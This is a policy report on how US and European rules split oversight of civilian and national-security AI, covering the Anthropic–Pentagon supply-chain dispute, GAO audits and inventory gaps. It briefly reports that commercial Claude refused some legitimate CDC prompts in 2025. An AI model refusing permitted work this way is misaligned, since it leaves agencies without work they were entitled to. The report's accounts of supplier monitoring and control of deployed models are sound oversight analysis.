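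Finally, an intelligence agency uses the model and the visa photos to identify people in surveillance footage. M-25-21 exempts an American intelligence agency from its minimum practices and inventory, whatever network the model runs on. The person in the footage will probably never find out and, like the challengers in *Clapper*, would struggle to sue without evidence of being a target. The AI Act does not cover a European agency's use, but the company must still build the model to the Act's standards. The European Court of Human Rights may hear a complaint from someone who cannot prove surveillance, but only if that person has some reason to suspect it.

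One of the three uses can also affect another. If the intelligence agency wrongly matches an applicant with a terrorist and warns the visa office, the office may refuse the visa. The applicant can appeal against the refusal under civilian rules, but those rules do not cover the match, where the error was made.

### Agencies with both kinds of work

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) processes immigration applications, screens air passengers, responds to hurricanes and analyses terrorist threats. The FBI investigates bank robberies and catches foreign spies.

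American policy divides these agencies first by office. M-25-21 exempts DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, the Coast Guard's intelligence arm and the FBI's intelligence elements from its minimum practices because they are part of the intelligence community. It does not exempt the rest of DHS, including border officers, or the rest of the FBI.

For everyone else, the rules depend on which computer system is being used. An FBI agent who searches for a face in an ordinary criminal database is under the civilian rules, while a colleague who runs the same search in a classified counterterrorism system is under the national security rules. The agency that owns a system normally decides which side it falls on, by filling in a checklist that NIST published in 2003. The working group that NSPM-12 set up could settle doubtful cases, although its job is cybersecurity rather than AI safeguards.

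An agency could in principle avoid the civilian AI rules by moving a tool to a classified network. Moving front-line tools is unattractive because thousands of officers would need security clearances and special terminals. Moving the analysis behind those tools is more plausible, such as software that helps decide who goes on a watch list. Such a move also has a larger effect since June 2026, when NSPM-11 removed the detailed rules for national security systems.

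NSPM-11 makes the boundary even less clear because the White House applied it to whole agencies, not just their classified systems. An unclassified DHS screening tool could therefore fall under both M-25-21 and NSPM-11. Travellers would not necessarily be worse off, since M-25-21's testing and appeals would still apply.

Some European agencies also mix these tasks. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, both gathers intelligence and conducts criminal investigations. Under its purpose test, the AI Act could exempt a face search while officers are watching a suspected network but cover a similar search once they are collecting evidence for a prosecution. Officers may find it hard to say exactly when the intelligence work became a criminal investigation.

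### How a supplier's rules enter security work

A commercial AI model also comes with rules set by its supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection for Claude, the general-purpose model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy.

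Anthropic weakened the last two layers for Claude Gov, its version for national security customers. The monitoring software gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not intervene. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

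Civilian settings can also obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this.

A supplier's usage policy can partly fill the gap that a national security exemption leaves, since it may prohibit uses that no AI rule covers. But it is a poor substitute for a public rule. The supplier may not know about a breach, the people under surveillance have no contract to enforce, and the government can switch to another supplier with looser terms. Voters also cannot remove a supplier's executives if they dislike the limits those executives set.

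### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also believed that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should set the limits on military operations, and that no supplier should have a veto over them.

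On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Civilian offices also lost access to Claude because of a disagreement about weapons and surveillance. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the housing finance regulator announced it was ending all use.

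Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company had insisted on limits beyond those set by law, sought an "approval role" in operations, become hostile in the press and questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

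Some of these charges are disputed. Michael later explained that the approval role referred to a meeting where Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it for an exception to one of its restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the questioned operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

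### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and a different court reviews each. In California, Judge Rita Lin paused the government's ban on 26 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported that the government appealed a week later. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.

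Lin gave a final ruling on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. The statute in that case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Whether a system falls into that legal category also determines which AI rules apply to it. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition. The company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. By then the government had shifted its argument to the danger that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

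Judge Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence included the government's own conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security just before declaring it a threat. Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March to say they were "very close here" on a contract. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose these broader penalties.

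The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is wider and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supplier's motives do not matter under this law. In response to the point about Anthropic's lack of access, the majority observed that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on regulation.

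Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and subversion, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label.

The two rulings are partly compatible, since the appeals court in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They are harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted, because Lin saw retaliation and the appeals court's majority saw a failed negotiation.

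Outside groups split along similar lines. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued in a brief for the government in Washington that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

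Both rulings stood in late November. Lin's ruling blocks the first designation and the wider government ban, but MeriTalk noted that it does not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. Michael said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Claude.

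On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

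### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

President Trump signed NSPM-11 while both cases were under way, and two of its clauses address similar problems. The first directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that staff depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no one can disable, degrade or materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

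An army has good reason to want this clause, because it cannot plan an operation around software that someone else might switch off. The same concern would apply to a supplier with no ethical objections, such as one that went bankrupt or came under foreign control. But the clause could also reduce safety. If a company discovers that its model gives dangerously wrong answers, under the clause it can offer a fix but should not be able to withdraw the model on its own.

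The clause's effect on usage policies is less clear. It concerns a supplier's *capability* to interfere, and Lin found that Anthropic had none once the Pentagon had deployed a model. A contract that prohibits certain uses does not prevent them by technical means. An agency could still argue that the right to cancel a contract over a prohibited use is a way of preventing use. It is also unclear whether the clause covers models that refuse certain requests because of their training, since nobody at the company has to act for them to refuse.

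The second clause directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. It also covers subcontractors, so a company cannot avoid it by supplying a model through a larger contractor. In its advice to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's four pillars into contract requirements.

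The memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct". A single refusal to sign a contract does not seem to be one, but a company that repeatedly insisted on the same restriction might risk termination. In theory, a supplier that repeatedly helped agencies use AI for unlawful surveillance would also qualify for termination, because one of the policies is that agencies should not do this. But it is hard to imagine an agency enforcing the clause against a supplier for doing what the agency had asked.

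### OpenAI's principles

OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in February. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), dated 8 July, announced a set of National Security Principles and listed three restrictions in that agreement. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions.

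The first two closely resemble the restrictions that Anthropic had refused to drop, and the third has no counterpart among them. Yet Hegseth's January strategy required "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts. OpenAI's restrictions may mostly repeat existing law and policy, in which case they would barely constrain the Pentagon further, or the Pentagon may have accepted terms from OpenAI that it would not accept from Anthropic. The contract's exact wording would settle this, but OpenAI's announcement does not quote it. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal.

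The companies also describe their role differently. OpenAI argues that the democratic process, not companies alone, should settle many of the most consequential questions about AI in national security, and that Congress should legislate on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic likewise accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but it claimed the right to withhold its product from two uses in the meantime. The difference matters most while there is no legislation.

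David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, helped OpenAI develop its principles. They cover police work as well as defence and intelligence, which the EU's AI Act treats separately. The principles are promises that OpenAI can change, and they apply only to its own products. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. One company's limits will not restrain a government for long if competitors offer similar products without those limits.

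### Influence in both directions

Civilian rules reach the armed forces through the products they buy. If a company has to document a model's training data for European hospitals, a defence ministry that buys the same model can ask for the same documents. American agencies also share some approvals. In June 2025 Claude received clearance under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, and for two of the Pentagon's own security levels. NSPM-11 should strengthen the influence of civilian rules, because it directs agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and to security staff.

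This influence is limited because it affects how a company builds a model much more than how an agency uses it. A company can also make a special version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and leave out some of the civilian safeguards.

In 2026 security officials also took a larger part in governing civilian AI. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes that order and NSPM-11, signed three days later, as a shift from deregulating the industry to integrating it with national security. In NSPM-11, the White House told the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. Officials may share threat intelligence with the companies, help vet their staff, join them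 in testing models for weaknesses and help protect their data centres.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House and AI companies were developing secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". In October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the task force had 120 days to analyse the risks and opportunities of AI in general, a much wider subject than intelligence work.

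Companies are making similar arrangements themselves. OpenAI gives selected governments, including those of Australia, Japan and Germany, special access to its models for cyber defence, and offers some American and allied partners a model for work on biological threats. Agreements between a company and governments, rather than a public rule, therefore help determine who can use some of the most capable civilian AI.

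There are good reasons to involve security officials. A model that can find flaws in software could help criminals and foreign spies, and intelligence agencies know more about those threats than most civilian regulators do. Some test results would also be dangerous to publish.

The United States had a similar argument over President Reagan's 1984 directive on computer security. The 2026 arrangements are milder than that directive, since the testing framework is voluntary and the partnerships are for willing companies. But companies that depend on federal contracts may feel less free to refuse, and Tucker reported that technology firms were pitching ideas partly to keep those contracts. The division of labour that Congress chose in 1987 could also work for AI, with intelligence agencies advising on threats and a civilian body setting the rules for models that the public uses.

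## Are the principles carried out on either side?

Neither side fully carries out its principles. The Pentagon has left almost half of its 2022 plan for responsible AI unfinished. Several civilian agencies missed OMB's April 2026 deadline for putting safeguards on their high-impact AI or switching it off.

### The Pentagon's unfinished plan

After adopting its five principles in 2020, the Pentagon spent two years working out how to apply them. A May 2021 memo set six "tenets" for what the department calls Responsible AI, including department-wide oversight, testing, and monitoring of systems in use. A June 2022 plan, known as the Pathway, divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office.

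The best evidence on what happened next is GAO's audit *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, published on 14 October 2026. Under the Pathway, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies (the Pentagon's "components") carry it out.

The CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). This is a rough measure because it counts easy and hard tasks alike. One of the first tasks the department finished was getting components to name or hire Responsible AI leads, which is much simpler than building tools to test a model. But the plan was nearly four years old by April 2026, and the department had little reason to understate its progress in its own records.

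The team in charge was also very small. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that a 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. In August 2025 the Pentagon had moved the CDAO down a level, so it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary.

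The components are supposed to share problems and solutions through a Responsible AI Working Council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. Some of that work was also about safety, which makes the gap look a little better, but officials from four components told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap and that collaboration would have helped. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and had trouble finding out what other components did.

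The council was inactive for most or all of the period when components had to prepare for the minimum practices in the White House's 2024 framework. It now meets again but still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it should meet. GAO recommended that the CDAO write one and deal with its staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

### Ten projects

GAO also surveyed ten components between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The components included the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision.

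| Answer | Projects, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The component had taken at least one step on governance | 10 |
| It had set up oversight bodies in its guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| It had set up oversight activities in its guidance, or begun to | 7 |
| The system's outputs will be continuously monitored after deployment | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
| The office had identified risks in operational use | 6 yes, 4 no |
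| No requirements for the project matched the tenets | 4 |

GAO cautioned that these results do not generalise to the whole department. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. The officials who answered were also describing their own projects and may have wanted them to look good.

The last answer is probably the most worrying, because engineers and contractors build to a project's requirements. If none of the requirements reflects the tenets, following the tenets depends on the goodwill of whoever is working on the project. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were at an early stage, so their teams may add such requirements later.

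The answers on monitoring are also poor, given that by the summer of 2025 the White House framework required agencies to monitor high-impact AI in national security systems. GAO was auditing the Pentagon's own guidance, not compliance with that framework, and some of the ten projects may not have counted as high-impact. Even so, someone helping to build a target recognition system should know whether anyone will monitor it in the field.

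NPR emphasized the six officials who had identified risks, but careful teams find risks. The four offices that had found none might have had very safe projects, or might not have looked hard enough.

Czyz also described the tenets as legally weak: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". A Pentagon instruction would have been more binding. The components were never very firmly obliged to carry out the tenets, so they have been slow to do so.

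### Earlier warnings

These problems predate 2026. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources they needed or the risks of adopting AI. In a later audit, GAO found that the department had no timeline for identifying its AI workforce and had made nobody responsible for completing that work, which makes a shortage of AI staff harder to fill. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the workforce were still open in May 2026.

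The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) described similar delays. The deputy secretary had set a June 2022 deadline for a directive defining the CDAO's powers, but the directive was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it needed and a shortage of people to publish policy. Meanwhile, staff elsewhere in the department were unsure what the CDAO was responsible for.

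The inspector general's report is limited evidence about ethics. The evaluators' main worry was that the Pentagon might not get the full benefits of AI, and they looked at strategy and policy documents rather than AI systems. They did describe the department's Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps teams compare a project with the principles, as voluntary. The Pentagon also fixed some of what they criticised. It finished an overdue implementation plan before the report came out, and by 2026 the directive was in force.

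In November 2024, Britain's defence ministry issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive on how staff should put the 2022 principles into practice. A directive is harder to ignore than a voluntary toolkit, but it is only evidence of what the ministry wants. Establishing whether staff follow it would take an audit like GAO's.

### Civilian agencies before 2026

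The civilian side started badly. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) checked 45 requirements in two executive orders and a statute on AI, including the order that set the civilian principles of 2020. It could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of them. Nearly half the agencies checked had not published an AI use inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The study relied on public information, so it would have missed anything agencies did without announcing it. This limitation doesn't affect the finding on inventories, because agencies were required to publish them.

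GAO then examined the inventories of 20 agencies for fiscal year 2022. Only five were complete, and the other 15 had gaps or errors.

Forty-one federal agencies listed more than 3,600 AI uses in their 2025 inventories, five times the 2023 total, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Some of the growth came from clearer reporting instructions. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mostly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

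Agencies labelled 445 of these uses high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An empty field doesn't prove that nobody tested the system, and agencies compiled these inventories before OMB's deadline for the safeguards. But it is a bad sign that so many systems were already in use without that information on record.

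Some of the gaps were in law enforcement, where mistakes can seriously harm the people affected. Hansen's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a finished impact assessment. According to FedScoop, immigration officers were using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs of their faces, while its assessment was unfinished.

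### What happened at the deadline

OMB's deadline fell on 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* contacted 28 agencies to ask what they had done, and compared some of the answers with their inventories:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.
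- The Department of Labor reported pausing or ending every use that fell short.
- NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that no independent review had taken place.
- The State Department had two high-impact uses left, and gave no information about appeals for either.
- The Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records system, and the Department of Energy removed it from two office assistants.
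- The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted updated inventories.

VA and Labor both withdrew systems around the deadline, and agencies that had ignored the compliance fields for months filled them in. This is the best evidence that a civilian deadline changes what agencies do, but it is still mostly paperwork. Nobody outside VA checked whether the 90 systems had passed a sensible test.

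Agencies rarely used waivers. The Department of Energy had one, for a document search tool that it did not consider high-impact. Several agencies had gaps in their safeguards, and because waivers were rare, many of those gaps were probably non-compliance rather than exceptions that a chief AI officer had approved.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard entries for its more than 50 high-impact uses. But Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified a licence plate tracking tool as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted every entry about its safeguards. Small pilots are exempt from most of the requirements. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration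 interviews had been in use since June 2025. Its previous inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

More encouragingly, the update showed that ICE had retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond. ICE gave no reason, so OMB's rules may or may not have been the cause.

### Avoiding the high-impact label

An agency can comply with the minimum practices by carrying them out or by deciding that a use is not high-impact, which takes much less work.

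There is no sign of mass relabelling between 2024 and 2025. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories and found that 85% of those in the old high-risk categories were still high-impact under the new rules. But agencies downgraded 32 uses and upgraded only eight. The downgrades included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, among them a system that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. The usual reason was that the AI's output was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

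Agencies also put 110 uses into a new category for AI that they presumed was high-impact but then decided was not. According to MeriTalk, DHS had 46 active uses in that category, almost as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact.

Some downgrades are reasonable. The Department of Energy's office assistants were versions of Microsoft Copilot, and most uses of Copilot are not very dangerous. But the "principal basis" test is hard to apply when a person makes the final decision with the AI's advice. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. That test would cover many more systems, including some trivial ones, but agencies would have less room to argue.

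The government has since encouraged agencies to read "high-impact" narrowly. In August 2026 the federal personnel office told them that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

An inventory that lists no high-impact AI uses may mean little, as the Small Business Administration shows. The agency reported none in the spring, but in September its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them and had never convened its AI governance board. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a pilot, missing from the inventory, to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot. The inspector general disagreed with managers,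 who said the use was not high-impact even though the model might flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

### From a principle to a requirement

The audits suggest that a principle needs at least four things before it affects a system: a named person responsible for it, a requirement in the contract or specification, a test that the system can fail, and a deadline with a consequence for missing it.

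One example is how the Pentagon's principle that AI should be "equitable" would apply to a model that recommends soldiers for promotion. The figures and terms below are illustrative.

| Element | The principle alone | A version that someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | "The department" | The head of the promotions office |
| Contract | Nothing | The supplier hands over its data sources, and error rates by sex, race and rank |
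| Test | "Minimise unintended bias" | For soldiers with equal ratings, recommendation rates differ between groups by less than 2 percentage points |
| Deadline | Nothing | Before first use and every year after that, or the office switches the model off |

Someone still has to choose the 2 percentage points, and reasonable people will disagree about that and about which groups to compare. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes a method for making such choices in defence. An independent ethics board with members from different backgrounds would first decide how to divide an AI system's life into stages, and in how much detail. It would then interpret each principle as specific requirements for each stage. Finally, it would set criteria, based on the system's purpose and context, for balancing the principles when they conflict. For example, a more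 explainable model might be less accurate, and the right balance for a promotion system could be wrong for missile defence.

The three illustrate their method with the British defence ministry's principles. The method is attractive mainly because it makes someone define the vague words before engineers start building. Its main weakness is that it needs an independent board with time to spare, and the Pentagon could not get its own council to keep meeting. The illustration also doesn't show that systems built this way turn out any better.

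The best-known experiment on whether good principles alone influence engineers is discouraging. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven written scenarios involving ethical decisions. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, but those participants made much the same decisions as the control group.

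This is one fairly small study, so it can't rule out a modest effect. Reading a code during a survey is also different from working for years in an organisation that takes it seriously, with colleagues who would notice a breach. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that a memo and a voluntary toolkit will change much by themselves.

Contracts may matter more than codes of principles, because agencies buy so much of their AI. Brookings found that contractors had worked on 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies reported who developed them. An Air Force response to GAO's survey said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Agencies can get that information much more easily before signing a contract than afterwards.

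### What a fair comparison would need

The Pentagon had not finished 45% of its tasks, and 85% of civilian high-impact uses had missing information, but these figures don't show that the security side is doing better. The first counts tasks in a plan, such as writing guidance, and the second counts AI systems with at least one empty field. The Pentagon could finish all 64 tasks and still have untested models. The dates also differ, since GAO surveyed the ten projects before the civilian deadline.

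A fair comparison would use similar systems from both sides, such as face matching or software for managing staff, chosen at random rather than by the agencies. Auditors with security clearances would ask whether each system was tested before deployment, whether it could have failed the test, and whether anyone changed anything as a result. They would need to see the test results rather than rely on agencies' answers, because NASA's answer to FedScoop was more flattering than its own inventory.

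The Pentagon would be a good place to make this comparison, since some of its AI falls under the national security rules and some under the civilian rules. Leadership, budget and culture would be roughly the same for both, so a large difference in testing would be decent evidence that the rules matter.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) comes closest so far to comparing the two sides. It examined 13 AI purchases: four at the Pentagon, four at DHS, three at VA and two at the General Services Administration. GAO asked whether the agencies systematically recorded what they had learned, for example about contract terms on testing and data rights, so that others could use it. None of the four did, and officials at each said this was because their agency's policies did not require it. The sample is small and the question is narrow, but GAO found the same failure on both sides.

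### Separation or shared causes?

Most of the failures seem to come from causes that both sides share. The clearest is a shortage of staff. The Pentagon filled three of its ten Responsible AI posts. Across the government, Brookings found only about 1,600 job listings since 2016 that mentioned AI skills, less than 3% of all technical listings, and 160 for full-time AI roles since the start of 2025. Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, said cuts to staff and contract support made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop for AI tasks. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. That might work for routine IT tasks, but it would be a poor substitute for human review of a benefits decision.

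Both sides also assign responsibility to bodies that don't meet. The council at the Pentagon, the government's largest department, had much the same problem as the board at the Small Business Administration, a small civilian agency.

The kind of work an agency does may matter as well. DHS and the Department of Justice are mostly under the civilian rules, yet both missed the April deadline, and much of their high-impact AI is for border control or policing. This is fairly weak evidence that enforcement agencies resist safeguards whichever rules apply to them, because Commerce and Transportation were also late and DHS had been through a partial shutdown of more than 50 days.

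Separation seems to cause some problems of its own. A Marine Corps response to GAO's survey noted that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A tool built for unclassified networks may take a long time to reach classified ones.

The larger difference is in deadlines. Civilian agencies had a public deadline to comply or stop, which prompted at least some of them to act. The Pentagon's tenets set no such deadline for individual systems, although the rescinded White House framework did. Putting the Pentagon's classified AI under the civilian rules would at least require officials to decide by a fixed date whether each untested system was worth keeping, though it would not fill the Pentagon's seven empty posts.

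## What does the separation do to oversight?

When a government moves an AI system to the security side, it usually changes who can check the system as well as which rules apply. Security AI has fewer overseers than civilian AI, but some of them can enter the agency and read its files, while most civilian overseers see rather little. This can work well if the security overseers have the time, technical skill and independence to use their access, but they often lack at least one of these.

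### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, calls the problem a "double black box". In Just Security's October 2024 collection of expert reactions to NSM-25, she explained that the algorithms are black boxes and that agencies are now using them in secret operations.

Secrecy and unexplainable models are worse for oversight together than either is alone. If a welfare office uses a model that nobody can explain, outsiders can still compare its decisions and notice who loses out. If a spy agency relies on human judgement, an inspector with a security clearance can ask the analyst for reasons. But if the spy agency uses such a model, outsiders can't see its decisions to compare them, and the analyst may only be able to tell the inspector that the model gave someone a high score.

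The argument fits some systems better than others, since an inspector can read the rules of a simple program line by line. Long before AI, intelligence agencies also relied on judgements that were hard to check, such as an officer's feeling that an informant was lying. But if the officer is wrong, the mistake affects one informant, while a model can make the same mistake about thousands of people.

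Deeks thinks agencies should have to justify their use of AI to people "somewhat removed from the fray". NSM-25 required reports to the president and the national security adviser, but she found no requirement to report to Congress. The accompanying framework did slightly better by requiring civil liberties officers to cover waivers in reports they already sent to congressional committees. In the same collection, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, was cautious about how much this would reveal, since earlier reports of that kind had often been "sanitized", perhaps because agency leaders vetted them.

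NSPM-11 doesn't require reports to Congress. When agency heads make an exception for a supplier, they report it to two White House advisers. The governance policy that the memorandum ordered should include "reporting requirements", but the White House did not specify who would receive the reports.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) places voters at the top of the military chain of command because they elect the president, and soldiers answer to the president through their commanders. Most democracies control their armies in roughly this way, and it does provide real accountability, but voters can only punish a president for failures they hear about.

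### The American channels compared

| Channel | Civilian AI | AI in national security systems |
|---|---|---|
| Public inventory | Yes, with gaps | No |
| Notice to the person affected | Seldom | Almost never |
| Appeal | For high-impact uses, when appropriate | No known right specific to AI |
| Inspectors general and auditors | Broad access, mostly public reports | Access with a clearance and some limits, partly public reports |
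| Independent review body | None for AI in general | A privacy board, for counterterrorism only, which lost its quorum in January 2025 |
| Outside approval in advance | None for AI in general | A special court, for some surveillance |
| Congress | Public hearings and documents | Mostly closed briefings, plus three legal duties to report on autonomous weapons |
| Courts | Possible, though M-25-21 gives no right to sue | Secrecy defeats many cases |

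### Inventories and records

The civilian inventories are incomplete but usable. Because DHS has to publish its list, reporters could see that ICE had relabelled a licence plate tracker as a pilot. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the minimal transparency standards that the Trump administration set. Nobody could write the same article about the NSA, because there are no public lists to compare.

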